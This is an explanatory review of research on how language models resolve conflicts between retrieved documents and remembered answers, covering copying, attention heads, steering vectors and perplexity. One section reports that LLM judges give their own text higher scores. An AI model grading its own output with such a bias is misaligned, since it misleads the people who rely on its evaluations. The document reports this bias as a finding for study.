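The added word did the most harm when BERT already ranked it as a likely answer. With birthplaces, naming a highly ranked wrong city almost always made the model stop predicting the right one, even with 20 sentences such as "Good to know" between the mention and the question. This suggests that mentioning a word adds to the model's existing tendency to give it as an answer. However, BERT is far weaker than a modern chatbot, and these figures measure how often it lost the right answer, not how often it switched to the added word.

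### Recall plus copying

The simplest explanation is that the model scores each possible answer from memory, raises the score of any answer that appears in the prompt, and gives the answer with the highest total. In this explanation, the model doesn't judge the quality of the documents.

Suppose that recall gives "Rowe" a score of 2 and "Pell" a score of 0, and that a document adds 3 to the score of the name it contains.

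| What the prompt holds | Score for "Rowe" | Score for "Pell" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 2 | 0 | Rowe |
| The Pell document | 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Pell |
| The Rowe document | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | Rowe |
| Both documents | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Rowe |

When the model sees only the Pell document, the boost from copying is larger than the lead from recall, so the model gives the document's answer instead of the remembered one, which looks like open-mindedness. When it sees both documents, the two boosts cancel and the lead from recall determines the answer, which looks like stubbornness. Xie and colleagues reported both results in 2023. Kortukov and colleagues also suggest that parametric bias may explain why the 2023 models preferred documents that agreed with their memory.

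This also explains why even a weak memory can decide the answer when both names get the same boost from copying. If that boost is much larger than the lead from recall, certainty should make little difference when only one name gets it. Consistent with this, Jeripity Venkata found that, after a single false sentence, four of five recent models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time, even on the questions where they were most certain of their own answer.

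In the table, the model keeps its memory answer every time it reads both documents, whereas GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 65.4%. The model can produce a figure like that only if the boosts vary from passage to passage, so that the rival answer's boost sometimes exceeds the memory answer's boost by more than the lead from recall. An average recall lead of 0.64 and an average boost of 1.48 per passage would reproduce GPT-4's ratios for one passage on each side and for two contradicting passages.

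These two numbers give predictions for GPT-4's other PopQA results. With two supporting passages and one contradicting, the sum gives a ratio of 89%, close to the published 91.0%. With one supporting and two contradicting, it gives 30%, far below the published 50.3%. ChatGPT's ratio with one passage on each side was below 50%, which doesn't fit equal boosts at all.

The 2023 experiment also does not easily fit the simplest version of this explanation, because its prompts listed both names as answer options. Each name therefore appeared at least once, whatever the passages said. The boost from a passage must then come from repeating the name or from presenting it as the answer, and responding to the latter is closer to reading the passage.

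Equal boosts also can't explain the test with bare answers, where cutting a passage down to its answer hurt the counter-answer but not the memory answer. We could assume that a mention boosts a name more when the model already remembers it, but then the effects of mention and memory would no longer simply add together.

### The same sum as Bayesian updating

A fair reader would compute a sum of the same form, with a prior in place of recall and the documents' weights in place of the copying boosts. The table would be the same if the lead of 2 were a prior of 0.88 for Rowe and each 3 were the weight of a document that is about 20 times as likely to appear if the designer it names is the right one.

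Counting how often a model keeps its remembered answer therefore can't show whether it reads fairly or just copies. The fit to GPT-4 can't show this either, because its successes and failures support both explanations equally.

Fair weighing and copying predict different answers when a name appears without any support. If a prompt contains the Pell document and the line "Unrelated text: Rowe", a fair reader gives the extra line no weight, so the score stays at 3 to 2 and the answer is "Pell". If the model copies names regardless of the label, the score for "Rowe" rises from 2 to 5 and "Rowe" becomes the answer. The "Unrelated text" results therefore count against the idea that these models only weighed evidence.

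Most answers didn't change, so these results don't show that copying explains everything. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer about 57 times as often as its memory answer with the original prompts, and about 6 times as often once the memory answer was added to the text. The odds shifted about tenfold (2.3 in log-odds), but the document still usually determined the answer.

For GPT-3.5, the odds only about doubled on most of the question sets, a log-odds increase of about 0.7. In the 2023 experiment, an extra supporting passage raised the log-odds for an earlier release of the same model by roughly 1 to 2. The questions and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but a bare name seems to have had less effect than a whole passage. The rest of the passage's effect could come from repeated mentions of the name or from the model processing the passage's content.

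### Could a mention count as evidence?

One could object that a mention is some evidence, though weak. In ordinary text, a name that appears near a question is more likely to be the answer than one that doesn't, so a model that has learned this might reasonably give the name a little weight, even under the heading "Unrelated text". On this view, the model is still weighing evidence but gives the label too little influence.

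However, words in the prompt also get a boost when they couldn't be evidence for an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word such as "Promotion" before questions like what colour mangoes are on the inside. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, words from the prompt became more probable as answers even when they made no sense. Their probabilities typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could rise 10 to 100 times. The researchers call this contextual entrainment. "Promotion" still rarely becomes the model's answer, because its probability is small even after a 100-fold rise, but the same boost could easily decide between two names that were already likely answers.

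Meaning also affects the size of the boost. Niu and colleagues found that false statements raised the probability of the words in them more than true statements did, even when the question was about something else. The fixed boost that the lighthouse table uses for every mention is therefore too simple.

The random words show that copying happens without testimony, but not how much of the effect of a plausible name like "Beyoncé" is copying. A better control would be to mention the name in a denial, such as "Rowe did not design the lighthouse". Treating this line as testimony should make the model less likely to answer "Rowe", while copying would make it more likely. The prompt could also state that a computer drew the name at random from a list, which keeps the mention but makes it worthless as testimony. The researchers should run both tests with a name that the model doesn't remember as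 well.

Some related experiments suggest that a denial wouldn't fully remove the effect. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models "do not mention X" and found that X became more accessible right afterwards, more so if a long or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a forbidden concept left a weaker trace inside the model than a plain mention did, but a much stronger one than no mention. But telling a model to avoid a word isn't the same as telling it that an answer is false, so neither experiment settles the objection.

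### Newer models and other distractors

No one appears to have repeated the "Unrelated text" test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, in which Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 open models, the newest from 2025. In one test, they put a true but irrelevant sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" The sentence contains the name of a wrong country but no information about Tokyo.

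For six versions of three models, this lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 55.9%. Most of the drop came from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. One tuned model, Mistral-7B, didn't get worse. People mostly use tuned models, so results from base models probably exaggerate the problem. A false sentence about Tokyo itself lowered the tuned Llama's accuracy more, to 55.3%.

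Whether larger models copy less depends on what they copy. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a statement or word in the text raised a token's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Between the smallest and largest models in one older family, with 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. In the largest model, a false claim therefore raised the score of its answer only slightly more than a meaningless mention raised the score of a random word, so copying could explain much of the effect. These were base models, much smaller than current commercial ones.

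Kortukov and colleagues found that the added line affected Llama2-70B less than Llama2-7B, but the two models were about equally affected when the answer they remembered occurred naturally in a document. Showing the models worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the bias. Extra training on each question set reduced Llama2-7B's average rise from 7.9 to 4.3 points, but on TriviaQA the rise grew from 7.6 to 9.7.

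Outside experiments, a document that corrects a model's remembered answer often mentions that answer too. For example, a page about a current office-holder tends to name earlier ones. Kortukov and colleagues checked questions whose answers change over time and found the model's remembered answer on 23–34% of the web pages that gave the current answer. About half of those remembered answers were wrong.

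*HoH* (2025), a benchmark for search-assisted models, found that adding an outdated passage to a relevant one substantially lowered accuracy. An outdated passage states the old answer as fact as well as mentioning it, so it could mislead even a model that never chose an answer just because it appeared in the text. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the outdated passage with one that mentions the old answer only to say it is no longer true.

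## Recall and copying inside the network

The answer "Rowe" doesn't show how much the model relied on recall and how much on copying. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also measure and change the calculations that produce the answer.

### The running state and the attention heads

For each token in the prompt, the network keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019). The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens and add it to the state of the current one. A head can, for example, carry the name "Pell" from a document to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The other part of the layer, the MLP, works on one token at a time.

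After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds. Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much each head and MLP raised or lowered "Rowe" relative to "Pell":

log-odds of "Rowe" over "Pell" ≈ sum of the contributions of all heads and MLPs

This resembles the sum of recall and copying that could explain the models' answers. But each attention head's output depends on its input, so changing one head can also change the output of later heads.

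Researchers intervene in the network to test whether a head affects the answer. They can switch the head off by setting its output to zero, or make it stronger or weaker by scaling the output. They can also patch the head by saving its output on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. Or they can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the running state.

### Memory heads and context heads

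Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. In Pythia-1.4b, an open research model with 384 heads, they found what they called a memory head, which mainly pushed the model toward the remembered city, and an in-context head, which mainly pushed it toward the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the memory head's contribution by −0.7, which reverses its effect, the model gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the remembered city 4% of the time. Making the model give the remembered city was harder.

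Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96% of these with the false answer. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total support for the true answer. They took information from the word "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

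A head that lowers the score of a copied name helps the remembered answer only if the copied name is the wrong one. With the Pell document alone, such a head would favour "Rowe". With both documents in the prompt, it could lower the scores of both names, and the experiments with one false sentence don't show which score would fall more.

Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used patching to find memory heads and context heads. They then switched off the memory heads to make the model rely on the context, or the context heads to make it rely on its memory.

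Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, though, they found only one head that strongly favoured the copied answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between the two answers depends on more heads in that model, or the method misses the important ones.

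The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads did. With the original prompts, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", that rose to 50% without any change to the heads. When they also strengthened the two heads, copied answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, so most of the lost copied answers were replaced by something other than the true answer. This fits Ortu and colleagues' finding that these heads mainly suppress copying.

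Dotsinski and colleagues also found that over half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and that the product's name often began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can copy "Honda" from such a prompt, so some of the apparent recall may have been copying too. Strengthening the two heads made the true answer more common than the false one only for vehicles, computers and telecoms.

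### Heads that do both

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged the idea that each influential attention head draws on either memory or the prompt. They compared three kinds of prompt: a question alone, a question after one false sentence, and a question after a coherent passage arguing for the false answer. The questions covered capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, authors, and companies' founders and headquarters.

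Researchers switched off parts of Google's Gemma model one at a time while asking it about capitals. Removing almost any part made the remembered capital less probable when the prompt contained no false claim, but more probable after a false passage. No single whole layer, when removed, made the remembered capital more probable in all three kinds of prompt.

Individual heads also changed roles. The researchers picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the document's answer after a single false sentence. Under the older account, these would be memory heads. After a false passage, however, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability. For one of them, removal raised it by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. Damage to the model might explain the decrease, since removing a useful part tends to weaken whichever answer is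 ahead, but it doesn't easily explain the increase.

Li, Chen and Tong call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that the same head can contribute to both recall and copying. They also describe a two-layer network, simple enough to analyse on paper, in which a single head does both jobs. It can take information from the subject of the question and produce the remembered answer, or take it from a word in the prompt and copy that word. Which answer the network gives depends on two products:

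copying: exp(attention score of the word in the prompt) × strength of copying

recall: exp(attention score of the subject) × strength of recall

The network outputs the answer with the larger product. In a further simplified version, ordinary training on both tasks can produce such a head. A conflict between memory and the document can therefore arise even if no part of the network compares their reliability.

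The effects of switching off heads don't add up, because heads affect one another. After a false passage, the remembered capital had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

The researchers' remedy, JUICE, runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads, typically five, that helped in every kind of prompt. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. Because the outputs are saved first, changes to early heads can't distort the signals taken from later ones. The table shows how often two models gave the remembered answer, as a percentage averaged over the six question sets.

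| Model and method | No false claim | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Jin and colleagues' method | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, JUICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

After reading a false passage, the unchanged models almost never gave the answer they remembered. Instructing Gemma to answer from memory raised its rate only to 10.5%. JUICE recovered most of the remembered answers by changing a few attention heads, so the passage had overridden the memory without making it inaccessible. JUICE also raised Gemma's average score from 45.0% to 66.2% on tasks that required following the prompt rather than memory.

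These results are good evidence that recall and copying compete. They are weaker evidence of what the chosen heads normally do, because the researchers selected heads for their effect on the answer and then amplified them beyond their usual strength.

### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the running state directly. For each of several thousand facts, they put a false answer in two kinds of sentence. One made a relevant false claim, such as that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas in a sentence about heirloom seeds. They averaged the model's internal states for each kind and took the difference:

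steering vector = average state with irrelevant sentences − average state with relevant sentences

Adding the vector should make the model treat a relevant sentence more like an irrelevant one and answer from memory. Subtracting it should make the model copy from the sentence instead. The researchers tested both directions on questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, a similar dataset. To restore recall, they started with an authoritative false claim that the model had accepted. To induce copying, they started with a vague sentence that it had ignored, such as "Official logs include the Americas entry."

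The table shows the highest success rate, in percent, at any layer. Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B each have about two billion parameters, and OLMo-2 has about one billion.

| Model | Recall restored, PopQA | Recall restored, EntityQuestions | Copying induced, PopQA | Copying induced, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 | 53 | 34 | 38 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 | 74 | 46 | 39 |
| OLMo-2 | 25 | 36 | 15 | 17 |

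(Three figures differ in the paper's text: 42% for restoring Gemma2-2B's recall on EntityQuestions, 73% for restoring T5Gemma-2B's recall on PopQA, and 54% for inducing T5Gemma-2B's copying on PopQA.)

The paper's subtitle is "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", although restoring recall succeeded more often than inducing copying in every row. By "easier", Farahani and colleagues mean that inducing copying required a smaller change and left the text much more fluent. They subtracted three times the vector to induce copying but added 30 times the vector to restore recall. In Gemma2-2B, they could induce copying by changing the state at the question's subject, the false answer or the last token, but could restore recall only at the false answer.

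They argue that an authoritative sentence has already drawn the model's attention to the false answer, so restoring recall requires breaking that link. When they added the vector at the false answer's token, later layers attended less to that token and more to the subject of the question, and the remembered answer became more probable. Adding it at the last token was too late to break the link. This fits Ortu and colleagues' finding that the main heads favouring the true answer work by suppressing the copied word.

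The two directions can't be compared fairly, though. The prompt told the models to copy an answer from the text if it contained one, and to use their own knowledge only if it didn't. That instruction may have made copying easier, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have shaped their results. The starting sentences also differed. The vague sentence doesn't support the name it contains, much like the "Unrelated text" line that Kortukov and colleagues added, so copying from it is a stranger mistake than accepting a clear false claim. That might explain why the success rates for copying were lower.

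### A direction that carries over between kinds of conflict

A steering vector might work only for the kind of prompt that produced it. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested this with four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters. They kept questions that a model answered correctly when asked in several ways but got wrong after a contradicting passage. They then subtracted the model's average state at the end of the question with the passage from its average state at the end of the question alone. Adding the resulting vector at one layer should push the model towards its memory, and subtracting it should push the model towards the passage.

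They tested the vector on NQ-Swap, which contains real search questions and passages with swapped answers. The figures are the percentages of outputs that contained only the remembered answer or only the document's answer.

| Model | Remembered answer, before and after a push to memory | Document's answer, before and after a push to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
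| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

Vectors computed from random splits of the data made little difference. The real vector also worked on other kinds of conflict. The vector from NQ-Swap raised Llama's share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on Li, Chen and Tong's coherent false passages, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, a set of edited facts. Some answers did not change even at the strongest setting shown. For example, one passage placed George V Coast, which is in Antarctica, in Africa, and the model still answered "Africa".

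Lou and colleagues also report gains on tasks where a model must use search results, past conversations or explicit rules. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% with documents that deliberately contradict known facts, but most other gains were only a few points. These gains are harder to interpret because the paper seems inconsistent about whether a positive or negative push makes the model favour the prompt.

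The most relevant result for confirmation bias comes from a control. The researchers computed two more vectors, replacing the contradicting passage with a supporting one or an irrelevant one. On the coherent false passages, the vector from contradicting text raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The vector from supporting text raised it to 72.6%, and the one from irrelevant text to 74.0%. The three vectors also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. (Some similarity is built in, because all three start from the same average for the question alone.)

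Lou and colleagues stress that the vector from contradicting text worked best, and conclude that it captures more than sensitivity to context. But text that agreed with the model produced a vector nearly as effective, so most of the effect didn't depend on contradiction. The vector seems mainly to control how much the model relies on the prompt. Confirmation bias would require the model to rely more on documents that agree with it than on documents that don't.

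### Testing both documents together

Lou and colleagues used supporting and contradicting passages in separate prompts, and Li, Chen and Tong excluded conflicts between supplied documents. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a network gives a contradicting document less weight because a supporting one is also present.

To test that, researchers could measure how much the Pell document changes the log-odds of "Rowe", first when they add it to the question alone and then when they add it to a prompt that already contains the Rowe document. With the invented lighthouse probabilities given earlier, the Pell document lowers the log-odds by 3.43 in the first case and 3.35 in the second, so that model hardly discounts it. If the second figure were half the first, the model would treat "Rowe" as about 18 times as probable as "Pell" after reading both documents.

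In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) already compare a model's scores with and without a document at each step of an answer, to make models follow documents more closely. They found that the conflict is concentrated in the few tokens that carry the answer, so the weights need to be measured at those tokens.

A fall in the second weight wouldn't be enough to show confirmation bias, because each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens, and any extra document can draw some away from the Pell document. The researchers would need a control prompt that replaces the Rowe document with an unrelated one of the same length. A model might also discount both documents just because they disagree. To rule this out, the researchers could train two copies of the model, one on texts crediting Rowe and one on texts crediting Pell, and give both the same prompts. If memory causes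 the discount, the Pell document should lose more weight in the copy trained on the Rowe texts.

Changing the order of the documents would help show at what stage the discount arises. In most chatbots, the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the Pell document comes first, the model's internal states for it are the same whether or not the Rowe document follows, so any discount must arise later, as the model produces its answer. If the Pell document comes second, the Rowe document can also change how the model processes it.

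Patching could distinguish these two possibilities. The researchers would save the states at the Pell document's tokens when an unrelated document comes first, then insert them into the prompt where the Rowe document comes first. If the Pell document regained its weight, the discount arose while the network was processing that document. If not, they could look for attention heads at the end of the prompt that cause the discount.

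They should also repeat the test with the Pell document cut to a bare mention of his name. If the discount stayed the same, it would apply to copying the name. If the discount were larger for the full document, the network would be giving less weight to what the document says.

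## Familiar wording and familiar subjects

A document that agrees with a model's memory is usually familiar in other ways too. Its wording tends to be easy for the model to predict, and its subject tends to have come up often in training. The model also tends to give the same answer however the question is worded. Unless an experiment separates these factors, researchers can mistake the effect of predictable wording or a well-known subject for confirmation bias.

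A familiar subject, a firm answer and familiar wording don't always occur together. Many texts mention Albert Einstein, but few give the first name of his maternal grandmother, so a model may know the subject well and still have only a weak answer about her name. Few texts mention the English village of Little Snoring, but those that do usually place it in Norfolk, so the model's answer about its location may be firm even though the subject is rare. A writer can also state a well-known fact in unusual words.

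### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure how familiar a text's wording is by its perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text easy to predict:

perplexity = (P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token N))^(−1/N)

The model gives each token a probability after reading the tokens before it. *Micro-Act* (2025) explains that perplexity is roughly the average number of options open to the model at each token. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

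In this invented example, each word is one token.

| Sentence | First word | Second word | Third word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Otters eat fish" | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| "Otters ingest fish" | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 8 |
| "Numbats eat termites" | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| "Otters eat gravel" | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 8 |

The probabilities for "Otters eat fish" multiply to 1/64, so its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The other sentences all have a perplexity of 8, but for different reasons. "Ingest" is an unusual verb, few texts mention numbats, and otters don't eat gravel. A high perplexity therefore doesn't show whether a text has odd wording, covers an obscure subject, or contradicts what the model has learned.

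Perplexity also depends on which model is used to calculate it. Some researchers use GPT-2 even when they are testing other models, which shows how ordinary a text is but not how familiar it is to the model being tested. Perplexity is also a limited guide to performance. *FAMICOM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that perplexity's correlation with accuracy weakened on tasks with more reasoning steps.

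### Who wrote the passages in 2023

In the 2023 experiment, each model wrote its own supporting passages, but ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passages for all eight models. Seven of the models therefore received supporting passages in their own words and contradicting passages in ChatGPT's. Models write by choosing probable tokens, so they usually assign their own text a low perplexity. A preference for familiar wording would have looked the same as a preference for evidence that agreed with their memory.

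ChatGPT was the only model that wrote both passages it read, and it showed no preference for its memory answer on either question set. GPT-4, which read one of its own passages and one of ChatGPT's, did show a preference. We would expect this if authorship mattered, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Two passages by the same model can also differ in perplexity, for example if the model recalled the details in one and invented them in the other.

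Xie and colleagues' pilot found no difference between opposing passages written by ChatGPT and those written by GPT-4, which is some evidence that authorship has no effect. However, models accept most coherent opposing passages when they see nothing else, so a preference for one author might only show when a model has to choose between two passages.

### Generated passages against retrieved ones

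In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) made GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old models, choose between a passage written by a model and one from Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers retrieved a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words and had a model write a background passage of similar length. The model being tested first answered from each passage alone. They kept only the questions where exactly one passage led to the correct answer, then gave the model both passages in random order.

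On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered some questions correctly only from the generated passage and others only from the retrieved passage. When given both passages, it answered 91% of the first group correctly but only 18% of the second.

A generated passage often agrees with the memory of the model that wrote it, so this could have been confirmation bias. To check, the researchers asked the models the same questions without documents. They then kept only the cases where memory, the generated passage and the retrieved passage gave three different answers. The table shows how often, in percent, two of the models gave each answer on Natural Questions. The retrieved passage's answer was correct in all of these cases.

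| Model answering | Model that wrote the passage | Generated passage's answer | Retrieved passage's answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13B | 67.2 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 26.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama2-13B | Llama2-13B | 69.9 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

When GPT-3.5 gave an answer from one of the two passages, it used its own generated passage 84% of the time. The figure was 83% before the researchers removed cases where answers coincided, so agreement with memory explains little of this preference. The preference was also much stronger than GPT-4's in the 2023 experiment, where its memorization ratio on PopQA was 65.4%.

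A passage GPT-3.5 writes also comes from its weights. If it names one person when asked directly and another when it writes a passage, its memory may partly support both answers. Removing the cases where the answers matched doesn't rule out these weaker memories. GPT-3.5 followed Llama2-13B's passages almost as often as its own, which partly addresses this concern, but two models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

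Tan and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the generated passages were more similar to the questions than the retrieved ones were. On TriviaQA, a measure of shared words averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, and models generally preferred generated passages more strongly when this gap was wider. Passages that resemble a question often answer it more directly, so the reader doesn't have to recognize synonyms or draw inferences. The researchers couldn't test this cause by experiment because they found it hard to get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

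The other cause is that generated passages are more complete. Search systems often cut articles into blocks of fixed length, which can leave out part of an explanation. When the researchers cut long generated passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's preference for them on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 74%, and Llama2-13B's fell from 80% to 61%. The cut passages were still in a model's style, so style can't explain the drop.

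These causes may have mattered less in the 2023 experiment with one passage on each side, because models had written both passages to support an answer to the question. But the results show that a model can strongly prefer one passage for reasons mostly unrelated to the answer it remembers.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

Language models that judge writing tend to give their own text higher scores. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Its judges favoured lower-perplexity responses more than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written them.

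Later work suggests that perplexity matters less than this. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for roughly 9–16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similarly low perplexity. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio used to measure self-preference should have fallen to about 1. It was 1.03 on a health benchmark but 1.48 on a programming one.

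*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges also scored the same text differently depending on who was labeled as its author. On average, judges gave their own text 5.16 when the label was accurate and 4.60 when it named another author.

But grading a text is different from using it to answer a question. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested both tasks with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Each model reworded 1,000 human-written passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO, a Microsoft set of search questions. On Natural Questions, the rewording lowered the average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, from 36.1 to 24.7 for GPT-3.5's versions and 19.4 for Llama 2's. The researchers then made true and false versions of each passage by changing the answer in it.

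When the models rated the passages, both gave higher scores to the reworded versions. This preference largely disappeared when they had to answer a question from one human passage and one of their own. The table shows how often they chose the true answer, in percent.

| Model and question set | True answer in the human passage | True answer in the model's own passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3 | 70.9 |
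| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | 67.3 | 68.0 |

When one passage was true and the other false, the models showed little preference for their own writing. They chose the true answer at nearly the same rate whether it was in their own passage or the human one, with a difference of less than one percentage point. When both passages were true or both were false, GPT-3.5 leaned slightly towards its own, choosing it 57–59% of the time. Llama 2 chose its own 52% of the time on Natural Questions and 41% on MS MARCO.

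GPT-3.5's preference returned when the researchers had it write a passage directly from a question and its answer, instead of rewording a human one. In a test with 100 passages, it preferred the generated passages to human ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. This supports Tan and colleagues' explanation, because GPT-3.5 strongly preferred text tailored to the question. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference, choosing the generated passages 38% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO.

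Wording also matters little when the documents aren't competing. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four open models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions. For three of the models, rewording every paragraph changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B did equally well whether a larger Llama or a Gemma model reworded the pages. Deleting about half the words made the text incoherent but lowered the three models' accuracy by only 2.3–4.2 points. The fourth model, Mistral Nemo, did slightly better with the altered text, apparently because it struggled with long prompts. But the researchers altered all five pages at once, so no model had to choose between a fluent page and an awkward one.

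### Why popularity is ambiguous

Xie and colleagues took the higher memorization ratios for popular subjects as a sign of stronger belief. But they measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which count how often people read about a subject and don't measure how firmly a model holds a particular fact about it.

A model also sees a popular subject's name and the phrases that usually accompany it more often during training. This could make the supporting passage easier for the model to use. It could also make the passage more detailed, because the model wrote it from memory. Either stronger belief or mere exposure could therefore produce a higher ratio for popular subjects when the prompt contains mixed evidence. But a better supporting passage can't be the whole explanation, because popularity also mattered when there was no such passage.

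In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du and colleagues measured how easily text changes a model's answer. They call this susceptibility:

susceptibility = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, text)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score measures how much knowing which text a model read would help predict its answer. It is zero if the model answers the same way whatever it reads.

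Researchers tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as what a place's official language is. Each kind covered 50 real subjects and 50 invented ones, and the sentences added to the prompts followed fixed templates, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz." In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, these sentences shifted answers about real subjects significantly less than answers about invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds for open questions, and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. The templates were the same for real and invented subjects, so phrasing can't explain the difference.

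A real subject is more familiar than an invented one, but the model may also remember an answer about it. The researchers tried to measure familiarity more finely by counting how often a subject and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the training text. Susceptibility fell somewhat as this count rose, with a correlation of −0.23. But the count would rise if the subject were mentioned more often, or if the same number of mentions included the answer more consistently.

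The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, but the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference between real and invented subjects. The difference generally grew with model size, so what a model retained from its training text must matter as well as what the text contained. In another comparison, susceptibility was lower for famous pairs of enemies than for famous pairs of friends on two phrasings of a question about their relationship. Both groups were well known, so the difference may come from how strongly the model already favored one answer, although the pairs may also have differed in how often they appeared in the training text.

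### Familiar names without a remembered answer

*MemoReason* tests whether unfamiliar names make a document harder to use. It uses 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions written about each. Each document also has ten fictional versions, which replace the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but keep the sentences and the required reasoning the same.

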